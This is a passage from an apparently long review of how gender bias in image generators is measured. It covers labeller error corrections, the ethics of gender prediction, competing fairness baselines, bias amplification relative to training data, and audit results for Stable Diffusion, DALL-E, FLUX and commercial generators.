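Both tests may use pictures in which gender is unusually easy to read, because the prompts specify it. A generator given the word "women" may draw every conventional sign of a woman, while one given only "a technician" may draw someone whose gender is harder to read. Audits of stereotyping use pictures made from prompts like the second.

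*EquiSteer* (2026), which proposes a method for balancing the people that generators draw, offers some evidence about neutral prompts. Two people labelled 200 pictures for gender without seeing the software's labels, and they agreed on 99 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs about as often, so the researchers used GPT-4o to check CLIP's labels on about 1,600 pictures from each of two generators. For Stable Diffusion XL, GPT-4o marked about 65 pictures as uncertain, and CLIP matched it on 98.4 per cent of the rest. For SANA-1.5, GPT-4o marked two as uncertain, and CLIP matched it on 99.7 per cent of the rest.

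| Labeller | Gender in the prompt? | Compared with | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Yes | Request | 99.7% | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön |
| CLIP | Yes | Request | 99.9% | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön |
| DeepFace | Yes | Request | 92.7% | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön |
| FairFace | Yes | Request | 99.2% | Wei and colleagues |
| DeepFace | Yes | Request | 81.3% | Wei and colleagues |
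| CLIP | No | GPT-4o | 98.4–99.7% | *EquiSteer* |
| Scoring software | No | One person | 96.4% | Contreras |

Judging by the *EquiSteer* figures, gender seems only slightly harder to read in pictures from neutral prompts, at least for CLIP. But the figures cover only eight occupations, and half the pictures came from the balancing method, which pushes each person towards a chosen gender. For the unmodified Stable Diffusion XL, the average skew was 0.399 with CLIP's labels and 0.415 with GPT-4o's, a difference too small to change any conclusion. CLIP's accuracy on gender doesn't extend to other attributes. It found only 48 per cent of the eyeglasses that GPT-4o found in pictures from the same generator, so a single agreement rate for several attributes is a poor measure of how accurately gender was read.

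### Correcting the share of men

Researchers can correct for labelling errors if they know the error rates for men and women separately. Let t be the rate at which the labeller calls men men, and f the rate at which it calls women men. The observed share of men is then

observed = t × true + f × (1 − true),

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed − f) / (t − f).

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, derived the same correction and tested it on about 2,000 hand-labelled Stable Diffusion faces. Their prompts named no gender. For "A photo with the face of an individual", the hand labels gave 81.4 per cent men, while CLIP gave 79.7 per cent. The correction brought CLIP's figure to 81.3 per cent. (Putting their published rates into the formula gives 81.7.)

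The correction matters more for a weaker classifier. Teo and colleagues tested one, VGG-16, that recognised 91.9 per cent of men but only 80.1 per cent of women. Of the faces generated by StyleGAN2, which works without prompts, it classified 53.2 per cent as women, compared with 64.2 per cent in the hand labels. The correction raised the estimate to 63.6 per cent.

Gupta and Brown's audit, which relied on DeepFace, reported 76.4 per cent men overall and 57.6 per cent in historically female occupations. Suppose that DeepFace had t = 0.99 and f = 0.13. These two rates are invented, although they give an average accuracy of 93 per cent, close to DeepFace's in the October test. The overall share would fall to about 73.7 per cent and the share in historically female occupations to about 51.9 per cent. Other invented rates with the same average accuracy have quite different effects:

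| Invented error rates | 76.4% becomes | 57.6% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly women labelled as men (t = 0.99, f = 0.13) | 73.7% | 51.9% |
| Equal errors (t = 0.93, f = 0.07) | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Mostly men labelled as women (t = 0.87, f = 0.01) | 87.7% | 65.8% |

Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to correct an audit's published share of men, or even to tell whether that share is too high or too low.

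Fewer studies measure accuracy separately for men and women, and they disagree on which gender is misread more often. When Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on faces showing six emotions, it recognised 100 per cent of the men, to the nearest per cent, and 97 to 100 per cent of the women, so f is 0.03 or less. Teo and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP, which recognised 99.8 per cent of women and 97.5 per cent of men, but they tested it on photographs of celebrities. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019) tested commercial face-analysis services on synthetic faces and found that they mistook men for women more often than the reverse. For DeepFace, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön give only the figure for men and women combined.

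Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error, always in the same direction, could explain away their main findings. Their argument is convincing for the 76.4 per cent figure. If the true split were even and DeepFace recognised every man, it would have to label 53 per cent of the women as men to produce that figure. But an error rate of about 15 per cent on women would be enough to produce the 57.6 per cent figure, and the October result does not rule that out.

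The audit's own check, which found two disagreements in 50 pictures, doesn't rule out a higher error rate for women. At the audit's overall rate, a sample of 50 would contain about 12 people labelled as women. If both disagreements were women whom DeepFace had labelled as men, it would have mislabelled two of about 14 women, or 14 per cent. A more useful check would sample equal numbers of pictures labelled as men and as women and report the errors in each direction.

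The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides by t − f. The increase is about 16 per cent for each of the three pairs of rates in the table, and uncertainty about t and f widens the margin further.

A harder problem is that the formula uses the same t and f for every occupation. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women as doctors and as nurses. The labeller mistakes a tenth of the women in doctors' coats for men and a tenth of the men in nurses' uniforms for women, and makes no other errors. The measured share of men will be 55 per cent among the doctors and 45 per cent among the nurses, a stereotyped difference of 10 points that is not in the pictures. Applying the same correction to every occupation would not remove this difference. Researchers would need error rates for each kind of scene, or at least a check that women in jobs stereotyped as male are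 as easy to recognise as women elsewhere.

### Illegitimate but sometimes valid

Even if the labels were accurate, one could object that software should not assign genders at all. Dong and Wang take this objection seriously, but they also accept that a woman who enters a computer science conference and sees a room full of apparent men can be right that she is outnumbered, without knowing anyone's gender identity. They reconcile the two positions by distinguishing a prediction's legitimacy (whether it deserves social authority) from its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure).

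On their account, a prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and every gender prediction does so to some degree. A wrong label misgenders someone, and transgender people bear much of that harm. Even a correct label depends on the assumption that outsiders can read a person's gender from a face or a name, which takes authority away from the person. Classifiers also entrench existing norms, because people can challenge one another's expectations but only the developer can change how a program separates men from women. The usual labels exclude nonbinary people, who identify as neither simply male nor simply female.

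Dong and Wang would still allow gender prediction for what they call imputation, which means filling in missing gender labels to describe or audit a system and drawing conclusions only about the aggregate. Even then, researchers must have no other reasonable way to get the benefit. A valid measurement does not count as a benefit if it concerns something trivial or leads to no action.

The validity of gender labels depends on which aspect of gender causes the disparity. A recruiter who discriminates based on online photographs is reacting to perceived gender, so labels inferred from those photographs can be a valid measure of the discrimination, though not a legitimate one. Self-reported identity would be legitimate but less valid, because the recruiter never saw it. For a wage gap, Dong and Wang instead treat self-reported identity as the valid measure.

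They also draw on the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. Imputed labels can measure traditional sexism, but they are unsuited to measuring oppositional sexism, and using them contributes to it.

Image generators are one of Dong and Wang's three case studies, and much of the usual objection to predicting gender does not apply to them. A label on a generated picture cannot misgender anyone, and perceived gender, the only kind present, is the right thing to measure. But the labels still reinforce gender norms and make gender prediction seem normal. Dong and Wang see some advantage in methods that group similar pictures without classifying each person directly, though they doubt that any method can avoid prediction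 completely.

They also advise, in general, preferring cues that people choose, such as clothing, makeup and hairstyle, to facial structure, partly because viewers use those cues too. Following this advice would change how many audits work. It also complicates the worry about clothing, because a labeller that ignored a skirt would be a poor guide to perceived gender, even though one that relied on a hard hat might build the stereotype under study into its labels.

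They also recommend averaging a classifier's continuous scores instead of converting each score to "man" or "woman". If a classifier gives each of ten people a 60 per cent probability of being a man, converting the scores makes the group 100 per cent male, while averaging them makes it 60 per cent male. The average is better only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that viewers would take about 60 per cent of such people for men. A classifier trained on real photographs may not be calibrated for generated images.

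### Objections from both sides

Critics of gender prediction can reply that the method can do harm even when the picture shows no real person. The software that labels a generated engineer can also be used to label a real woman at a bathroom door, and every audit that reports 99 per cent accuracy encourages people to use it. Dong and Wang concede that the boundary between imputation and other prediction is blurred, since a tool built for one can be used for the other. This is a good reason to prefer hand labels or less direct methods where they are practical, but a weaker reason not to count gender at all.

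It is also unclear whose perception of gender the labels represent. Dong and Wang say that in cases of discrimination, the relevant perception is usually that of the person making the decision. A generated picture has an audience but no such decision-maker, and they acknowledge that perceptions of gender vary with time and culture. The high agreement among human labellers is limited evidence of how a wider audience would perceive the pictures, because the labellers were often small groups of specialists. *EquiSteer* used two people from its own laboratory, and both labellers for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* had advanced degrees in computing or a related field.

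Conversely, one could question whether gender labels on invented people are illegitimate. Dong and Wang consider a label illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and labelling a generated face restricts nobody directly. Their case therefore depends on indirect effects on norms and on acceptance of the technology, which they argue for but do not measure for generated pictures.

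Refusing to count people by gender also has drawbacks. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to detect disparities in car loans, and opponents of the agency attacked the estimates as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang fear that rejecting all imputed labels would help people who want discrimination to go undetected. Their concern is a reason to judge each measurement on its merits, but it doesn't show that any particular measurement is valid.

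### What two labels cannot detect

An audit with two gender labels cannot detect stereotypes in how a generator draws men and women. A generator that drew equal numbers of each in every occupation would get a perfect score even if every woman had long hair and makeup and every man had a beard. The audit would not show that the generator never draws masculine-looking women, feminine-looking men or people whose gender viewers would find hard to judge. Such uniformity also makes labelling easier, so part of the high accuracy in the tests above may reflect how conventionally the generators draw men and women. For example, marked sex characteristics made the images in *Beyond the Prompt* easier to label.

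An "unclear" category helps only a little, because it groups a surgeon in a mask with a person who looks androgynous. Adding a "nonbinary" label would not solve the problem either, since nonbinary people do not share a particular look and a classifier would have to rely on a made-up one. Wei and colleagues conclude that audits that include nonbinary people need different methods, such as working with nonbinary communities, and that better classifiers will not be enough.

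## What distribution would count as unbiased?

The surplus of men in Gupta and Brown's images of engineers is nearly four times as large when measured against an equal split as when measured against the American workforce. Neither the images nor the methods for changing them can be used to determine which comparison is right. *LightFair* (2025) describes a way to adjust Stable Diffusion, which had been generating nine male doctors for every female one. The method could target seven men to three women or the reverse. *FairGen* (2025) proposes another adjustable method but leaves the definition of a fair distribution out of scope because it may depend on the use.

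In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reserve "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for an ideal that someone has to choose. But a disparity is measured against a baseline, so measuring bias also requires choosing one.

### Five candidate baselines

An equal split is the simplest candidate, and it is the target of *EquiSteer* and many other balancing methods. It needs no statistics and stays the same in every country and year. Another argument for it is that "a doctor" gives no reason to prefer a man or a woman, so perhaps the generator shouldn't show one more often than the other. However, equal standing doesn't imply equal numbers. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) gives the example of heterosexual and homosexual couples, who should have equal rights but are not equally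 common. This objection matters little for "a person", since men and women are about equally common, but it matters more for "a car mechanic". Women made up 1.8 per cent of American automotive mechanics in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so an equal split would show nearly 28 times their actual share.

The obvious alternative to an equal split is the present workforce, which exposes errors that an equal split hides. In Gupta and Brown's audit, 42 per cent of the nurses generated by one version of Stable Diffusion were men, which is 8 points below an even split but 29 points above the real share. The main objection is that the workforce is partly a product of past exclusion. If employers kept women out of a trade for decades, a generator that reproduces the resulting imbalance will count as unbiased.

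A third option is to compare the generator's output with its training images, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did for Stable Diffusion in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. Unlike the other two options, this comparison can show whether the generator adds a skew of its own. But it is only possible where outsiders can search the training data, and a generator that reproduced a very skewed collection would count as unbiased. Seshadri and colleagues note that merely preserving a bias may be undesirable.

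The target could instead come from statistics for the user's region. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system in which the user picks a country's statistics, global statistics, a uniform split or a custom target. A language model looks up the shares and gives its sources and confidence, and the system then writes separate prompts for each group in those proportions. If the model finds no reliable statistics, the system uses a uniform split unless the user has specified another split. Most of their tests concern skin tone, though they report that the mechanism also works for gender. They accept that a user may choose a biased target and claim only that everyone can see the target and check the pictures against it. A regional default would be harder to defend than a target the user chose, because the pictures may be meant for another region, as when a user in Tokyo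 illustrates a brochure for Riga.

Finally, one could require variety without setting a share, for example that women appear at least once in a batch of pictures. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports this kind of coverage separately from the overall balance. With 20 pictures, raising women's share from 5 to 10 per cent increases the chance that at least one woman appears from 64 to 88 per cent, while raising it from 45 to 50 per cent makes almost no difference. The requirement therefore targets near-total absence, which is where people with different ideals are most likely to agree. Because it applies to each batch, it also concerns what a single user sees. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of search and recommendation software, warns that fair results later may not make up for unfair results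 now when the concern is the people shown. But the requirement is weak, since the imaginary Generator C, whose pictures show 90 per cent men, would usually satisfy it.

### One occupation, several verdicts

These baselines can differ widely for "a doctor". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that on average just over half of doctors in its member countries were women in 2023. The share was over 70 per cent in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, and around 25 per cent in Japan and Korea. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* reports 40.8 per cent women in a sample of training pictures whose captions mention a doctor. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version, produced 33.7 per cent women for "A photo of the face of a doctor" and 57.6 per cent for "A photo of a doctor at work".

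An auditor might accept a generator if its gender share is within 10 percentage points of the target or, under the variety requirement, if a set of 20 pictures has at least a 95 per cent chance of including both genders.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | "Face of a doctor" (33.7% women) | "Doctor at work" (57.6% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | Fail | Pass |
| Workforce, OECD average | Just over 50% | Fail | Pass |
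| Training pictures | 40.8% | Pass | Fail |
| User in Japan or Korea | About 25% | Pass | Fail |
| User in a Baltic country | Over 70% | Fail | Fail |
| Both genders in 20 pictures | No target | Pass | Pass |

Four of the six verdicts reverse when the wording changes. The verdicts also depend on the tolerance, since at 5 points both wordings would fail every test that has a target share. Smith and colleagues found that audits that only name a target are much more common than audits that also define how large a departure is acceptable. Without a tolerance, auditors can report a generator's distance from the target but not whether it passed.

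### Which workers does the word mean?

A workforce comparison also requires matching the word in the prompt to a category in the statistics, and Gupta and Brown acknowledge how uncertain this can be. American statistics, for example, have no single category for "cleaner". By their figures, women are about 29 per cent of janitors and building cleaners but about 89 per cent of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used 46 per cent, which they describe as a weighted average of the two.

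Other figures give different answers. A table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, matches labour categories to prompt words for an earlier audit. In it, women are 39.7 per cent of janitors. Combining janitors and maids, weighted by the table's employment numbers, makes cleaning a mostly female job, with about 59 per cent women. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also has a category for cleaners of vehicles and equipment, which was 20.7 per cent women in 2025.

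Women made up 14 per cent of the 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced for "cleaner". That is about 7 percentage points below their share of vehicle cleaners, 15 or 26 below their share of janitors, 32 below Gupta and Brown's average, 45 below the reweighted average and 75 below their share of maids. Gupta and Brown argue that the ambiguity doesn't change the direction of their finding, and that is true for all of these comparisons, but the size of the gap depends mostly on which one is used.

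"Scientist" has the same problem. Gupta and Brown compared it with a broad category that is 48 per cent female and includes psychologists (about 75 per cent women), biologists (about 50 per cent) and physicists (about 20 per cent). The four versions drew between 1 and 18 per cent women. The highest figure is close to the share of women among physicists but about 57 points below the share among psychologists. "Babysitter" has no category of its own, so they used childcare workers instead.

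Narrower prompts help because "janitor" and "maid" each have a clear counterpart in the statistics. But some narrower words indicate gender. "Waiters and waitresses" is a single category, 68.2 per cent female in the Hugging Face table, and using either word in a prompt would specify which gender to draw. Small occupations may have no baseline. For example, the Bureau publishes no share of women for air traffic controllers.

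### The bias amplification paradox

Matching is just as difficult when the baseline is the training data. Seshadri and colleagues began with earlier studies, which had reported that models exaggerate the skew in their training pictures. This was puzzling because a generator learns to imitate those pictures and would be expected to reproduce their skew.

One study took a random sample of 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations from LAION, the public collection of captioned web pictures behind Stable Diffusion, choosing from pictures whose captions mention the occupation. It then compared the share of women in each sample with the share in generated pictures. Women were 20.6 per cent of the engineers in the training sample but at most 2.6 per cent of the generated ones with any of the prompt wordings tested. Averaged over occupations and four prompts, the gender split in Stable Diffusion 1.4's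 pictures was 12.6 percentage points further from 50–50 than the split in the training sample.

This comparison assumes that every training picture of an engineer shaped what the generator learned from the word "engineer" alone. But 59.5 per cent of the captions stated the person's gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a name, while the prompts never did. Among pictures of mechanics, 68 per cent of those showing women had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30 per cent of those showing men. At those rates, dropping all pictures with such captions would cut women's share of the training mechanics from 17.6 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is closer to what the generator could have learned about a mechanic of unstated gender. When these pictures were removed for every occupation, average amplification fell to 8.7 points.

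The captions and prompts also differed in meaning. The captions for "president" included heads of companies and other organisations, while the generator drew heads of state, often American ones. The team therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation that most resembled the prompt. This reduced amplification to 6.8 points, and also removing gendered captions reduced it to 4.4. The remaining amplification was 8.7 points for the prompt "A portrait photo of" and 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of", which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

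Finally, the researchers removed the mismatch entirely by using the training captions as prompts. Amplification was then 0.7 points. This figure understates the problem because some captions specify gender, for example by mentioning a woman. For captions that left gender out, amplification was 2.1 points, which is small but statistically different from zero.

The apparent amplification was thus mostly a result of comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. Users still get the full skew, because hardly anyone writes prompts like web captions. When asked for "a photo of the face of a mechanic", Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed a woman 1.6 per cent of the time. The generator also learned from uneven captions that are arguably a stereotype themselves, since people who wrote "female mechanic" more readily than "male mechanic" were treating the woman as the exception.

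The average also leaves out some of the largest changes, because it excludes occupations where the majority gender differs between the training sample and the generated images. Women were 65.2 per cent of supervisors in the training sample but between 4.8 and 18.3 per cent of the generated ones, so supervisors did not count towards the 12.6 points.

A later study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, compared a related collection with Stable Diffusion's pictures across a much larger set of roles and descriptions. A straight line through the shares of women in the two sets accounted for 63 or 64 per cent of the variation between categories, depending on the version. This is good evidence that the training data largely determine which roles the generator draws as female. It is little help in measuring amplification, because a generator that doubled every skew in its data would produce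 a steeper line that still fit perfectly.

### Two meanings of amplification

Other researchers use "amplification" for a comparison with the workforce. Seshadri and colleagues consider both comparisons useful but say they answer different questions. Two of their 62 occupations show how far the answers can differ. The workforce figures below come from the Hugging Face table for chief executives and the Bureau of Labor Statistics for pilots.

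| Prompt | Women generated | Women in training sample | Women in US workforce | Amplification of training data | Amplification of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a CEO at work" | 11.9% | 15.0% | 29.1% | 3.1 points | 17.2 points |
| "A portrait photo of a pilot" | 12.2% | 30.4% | 7.0% | 18.2 points | −5.2 points |

For chief executives, most of the gap between the generated images and the workforce was already present in the training images, so a developer who wanted to match the workforce would have to look at the training data. For pilots, the generator drew a much smaller share of women than its training sample contained, but still a larger share than among real pilots. Whether the generator "amplifies bias" for pilots therefore depends on whether the baseline is the training sample or the workforce.

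### What are the pictures for?

People who prefer different baselines often want different things from the pictures. Gupta and Brown come closest to the view that a set of pictures should describe the world accurately, as a statistic should. They also measure skew from an equal split, but they urge auditors to compare output with "demographic ground truth", and they worry that generators follow old stereotypes instead of showing who holds the jobs today. The argument for this view is strongest if viewers treat the pictures as evidence about the world, and weaker for someone who only wants one picture of an engineer for a poster.

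Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, defend a view closer to the second position, that pictures should not entrench existing patterns. Their principle is that statistics about a group should not be overgeneralised to individuals. When a request has no factual answer, such as one for a portrait of the person most likely to shoplift, they want the model to choose at random. This principle clearly rules out a generator that always draws the majority group. It less clearly requires equal numbers, because a generator that drew women for 16 per cent of its engineers would not be assuming anything about a particular engineer. Justifying an equal split requires the further claim that pictures should weaken the link between gender and occupation.

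Huang and colleagues' scoring rule gives full marks for an even spread, but also for identical answers to opposite requests, such as for the most and the least likely shoplifter. A generator that always draws men would therefore get a perfect fairness score. They accept this, reasoning that such a generator does not treat any group differently from one request to another. In effect, the rule penalises stereotyping but not a general tilt towards men.

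A third group wants the generator to do what the user intended and nothing more. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, identify this as the dominant aim in the design of image tools. Their examples include Promptify, whose designers want to help users reach their "intended creative output". This approach respects the user but offers little guidance when the prompt omits gender because the user never thought about it. If the user pictured a man without noticing, following that intention reproduces the stereotype.

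Shaw and colleagues reject the aim, and they also criticize diversity that developers impose without explanation. They had 29 people make collages with four interfaces. One silently rewrote prompts to add diversity, while another offered competing interpretations of the subject, with reasons drawn from Wikipedia, and let the user choose. Participants cited diversity as a reason for including a picture 48 per cent of the time with the interface that offered a choice and 28 per cent with the one that rewrote prompts, whose additions they tended to find inauthentic. This was a small laboratory study of willing participants, and most people who want a quick picture may not want to weigh interpretations first. Still, it suggests that diversity conflicts with users' intentions partly because the system makes the choice for them.

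### Requests about the past

All three views allow a picture of "a doctor" to show a man or a woman, because the phrase does not refer to a particular person. But "the signers of the Declaration of Independence" refers to a known group of men, so any picture that shows a female signer is inaccurate. The right test for this prompt is whether each picture matches the historical record, not the gender distribution across many pictures.

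The two tests can conflict. Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy limits entropy when a request has one correct answer, and that a generator that is always right has zero entropy. An instruction to diversify every picture will therefore cause errors on such requests, as users of Google's Gemini discovered in 2024.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much prompting for diversity reduces the accuracy of historical images. They compiled 756 records of groups who took part in historical events, 156 of them concerned with gender, and asked generators to draw the participants. Without further instructions, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was right about which genders were present 78.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt added that people of any gender could fill the role, accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent. It rose to 79.3 per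 cent when a language model first looked up who had taken part and added the facts to the prompt. The reference labels were also produced by a language model, from Wikipedia, and human checkers judged about 94 per cent of a sample of the gender labels correct, so small differences in these scores mean little.

Many requests fall between the two kinds. "A doctor in Victorian London" names no individual, but the profession was then overwhelmingly male, and the workforce of that time and place seems a better baseline than an equal split or today's statistics. Shaw and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line even for named figures. They point to the musical *Hamilton*, which won acclaim with actors of colour as the Founding Fathers. But its audience knew that the casting was deliberate. When a user asks for the Founding Fathers, the generator has no reason to depart from the historical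 record unless the prompt asks for a reinterpretation, such as an all-female cast.

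## What have audits found since 2022?

Audit results are much more consistent on which jobs lead to pictures of women than on the overall share of women in generated images. Almost every generator tested draws nurses as women far more often than it does construction workers. But when a prompt gives little hint of gender, some generators mostly show men and others mostly show women. Successive products from one developer have also shifted, some toward showing more men and others toward showing more women.

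### The first audits

Several audits in 2023 followed Cho and colleagues' 2022 audit. In one, Federico Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion plain descriptions of people, including their occupations, and reported that the pictures amplified gender and racial stereotypes. According to Naik and Nushi, Bianchi's team also found that neither carefully expanded prompts nor the safeguards in OpenAI's DALL-E solved the problem. Hammad and Sowah found that the study contained too few numbers to compare the two generators.

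The news organisation Bloomberg analysed Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers in the same year. According to Hammad and Sowah, it found that women were 7 per cent of the doctors in the pictures but 39 per cent of real doctors. They add that Bloomberg did not name the version it used. Results vary greatly with the version and the wording of the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues got 34 or 58 per cent women doctors from Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt, while Hammad and Sowah got none from two later models in the family, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade.

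Naik and Nushi made 50 pictures per prompt with DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, and had three crowd workers label each picture. For the prompt "person", 70 per cent of DALL-E 2's pictures showed men, while 66 per cent of Stable Diffusion's showed women. Some of this difference may come from the prompts' wording, because Naik and Nushi asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of" each subject and Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" it.

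They also compared 43 occupations with the American workforce. Women's share of the pictures was within 5 percentage points of their share of the workforce in only eight occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. The gaps are partly due to the small samples. With samples of 50, even a generator that matched the workforce exactly would miss by more than 5 points about half the time in an evenly split job, though it would still do much better than eight out of 43. Occupations with a higher share of women in the workforce generally had a higher share in the pictures too, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 for the two generators. DALL-E 2 also stereotyped personality traits. Every "rational" or "strong-minded" person it drew was a man, while "warm" and "sensitive" people were women at least as often as men.

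### Activities, places and objects

Girrbach and colleagues looked for the same patterns beyond occupations. Their 3,217 prompts covered 1,405 activities that American crowd workers had recently done, 737 places, 500 common objects and 575 occupations. They used five models that anyone can download: FLUX and its faster variant FLUX Schnell, from Black Forest Labs, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 3.5 Medium and 3.5 Large, from Stability AI. The models generated 3,217,000 pictures, of which 2,293,295 were usable. The team grouped prompts with similar meanings and averaged the share of women across the five models.

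| Kind of prompt | Groups with many women | Groups with few women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, computer games 9% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, baseball 7%, shipping 10% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary 90%, social work and similar 90% | Installation 0%, construction 1%, rail 1% |

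Occupations gave the most extreme results. Most produced images almost entirely of men, and a smaller number produced images almost entirely of women. Objects gave the mildest results. Few led only to men or only to women, and the typical share of women was about 40 per cent. Places strongly favoured men, and only four groups of places had a majority of women. An audit restricted to occupations therefore overstates how sharply these generators divide men from women in general, but not how often they favour men.

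Within the home, women made up 68 per cent of the people doing laundry, 66 per cent of those washing dishes and 65 per cent of those making beds, while men made up 95 per cent of those doing outdoor work. In paid work, women were a majority in teaching, writing and work with animals, but 34 per cent of the people doing "regular work" and 24 per cent in prompts about money. Some of these associations match how people divide their time, but others do not. Girrbach and colleagues cite research showing that the stereotype of the typical computer gamer as male is exaggerated.

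The figures for single groups of activities are less reliable than they look. The prompts in one of the most male groups, about parents and sons, contain the word "son", so they were not gender-neutral. The mowing group was 3 per cent women when the team grouped all the activities but 15 per cent when it grouped only household chores, because the two versions of the group contained different prompts.

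The researchers could compare the pictures with the American workforce for 365 of the occupations. Where most real workers are men, the pictures showed an even larger share of men in 79 to 88 per cent of occupations, depending on the model. Where most are women, the two FLUX models increased women's share in just over 60 per cent of occupations, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in 53 per cent and the other two Stable Diffusion models in about 41 per cent. Girrbach and colleagues write that the Stable Diffusion models reduce the imbalance in female-majority jobs more often than they amplify it, but by their own figures this is true of only two of the three. The cases counted as reductions would also include a job that is 90 per cent female in reality but entirely male in the pictures, even though that is a larger imbalance.

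For a few jobs, the models seem to draw the gender that is most common in related jobs. All five models drew dental hygienists and dental assistants as mostly women, and most people in those jobs are women. Three of the five also drew dentists as mostly women, although only about 40 per cent of American dentists are. A learned association between women and dental surgeries in general could explain this result, but the study did not test that explanation.

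The five models largely agreed on which prompts led to images of women, especially for occupations and activities. Only two companies made the models, so this agreement is weaker evidence of a universal pattern than agreement among models from five developers would be. Girrbach and colleagues saw no sign that larger models were noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

### Commercial generators

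Contreras covered the wider range of developers, testing 13 commercial generators from eight companies in July and August 2025. Their average results for jobs resemble those of the open models.

| Jobs | Men in the pictures | Men in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

The share of men differed between male-typed and female-typed jobs by 70.5 points in the pictures and 64 points in the workforce, so the generators exaggerated the real difference only slightly. They departed further from the workforce in jobs without a strong stereotype, where the share of men was about 18 points higher in the pictures. The workforce figures are medians of numbers retrieved by four language models, so small differences are weak evidence. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software generated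 the prompts and scored the pictures.

The generators differed most in the jobs without a strong stereotype. Men made up 40 per cent of the workers pictured in these jobs by Runway's Gen-4, 44 per cent by Google's Imagen 4, 88 per cent by OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and 96 per cent by Recraft V3. With 25 pictures per generator, the margin of error is up to 20 points, so generators with similar figures can't be ranked, but the highest can be distinguished from the lowest. By contrast, in 12 of the 13 generators the share of men differed by at least 55 points between male-typed and female-typed jobs. In Amazon's Nova Canvas, it differed by 26.5 points.

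DALL-E 3 departed much further from the usual pattern. Hammad and Sowah used it to make 50 pictures for each of 30 prompts, and 28 of the prompts produced more women than men. Women were 82 per cent of the surgeons and 78 per cent of the chief executives, while Stable Diffusion XL drew 98 per cent of the surgeons and all the chief executives as men. OpenAI's software had rewritten the DALL-E 3 prompts, often adding a gender. Job stereotypes can hardly explain why DALL-E 3 drew surgeons, pilots and scientists mostly as women, but its results were not evenly split either.

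*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used five generators to make 21,140 pictures for 151 occupations and labelled them with FairFace. Midjourney 6.1, Playground 2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed more than 55 per cent men, DALL-E 3 was about even, and FLUX.1-dev showed more women. Midjourney also showed more men than women in the much smaller sample from *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*. Across all five generators combined, English prompts produced 86 per cent men in construction and maintenance but 28 per cent in healthcare and social services.

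Klassert and colleagues report an average skew of 0.195 for DALL-E 3 and 0.381 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, out of a maximum of 0.5. They made only four pictures per prompt. If they calculated skew for each prompt separately, a generator with no skew would average about 0.19 by chance, which is close to DALL-E 3's score. Their own chance baseline assumes the spread expected from about 25 pictures per prompt, which is too narrow for samples of four.

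The researchers also compared the pictures with German employment statistics and found no general increase in bias, whereas most researchers who use American statistics do find one. Four of the five generators showed a smaller share of men in technical work than the German workforce has. The comparison is rough because the official German categories did not closely match the 151 occupations in the study.

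### "A person" and "someone"

Balestri found strong, opposite gender defaults in two image generators when prompts named no job. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image showed women in 93.7 per cent of its pictures, while GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 70.6 per cent. He labelled his 3,200 pictures with DeepFace, and each prompt included the word "photorealistic".

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
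|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6 per cent of its pictures overall, but the prompt "someone" produced 72.5 per cent women. With 400 pictures per prompt, the margin of error is at most 5 points, so chance cannot explain the reversal. The overall figure averages four very different results, and an audit that had used only "someone" would have reported a default to women.

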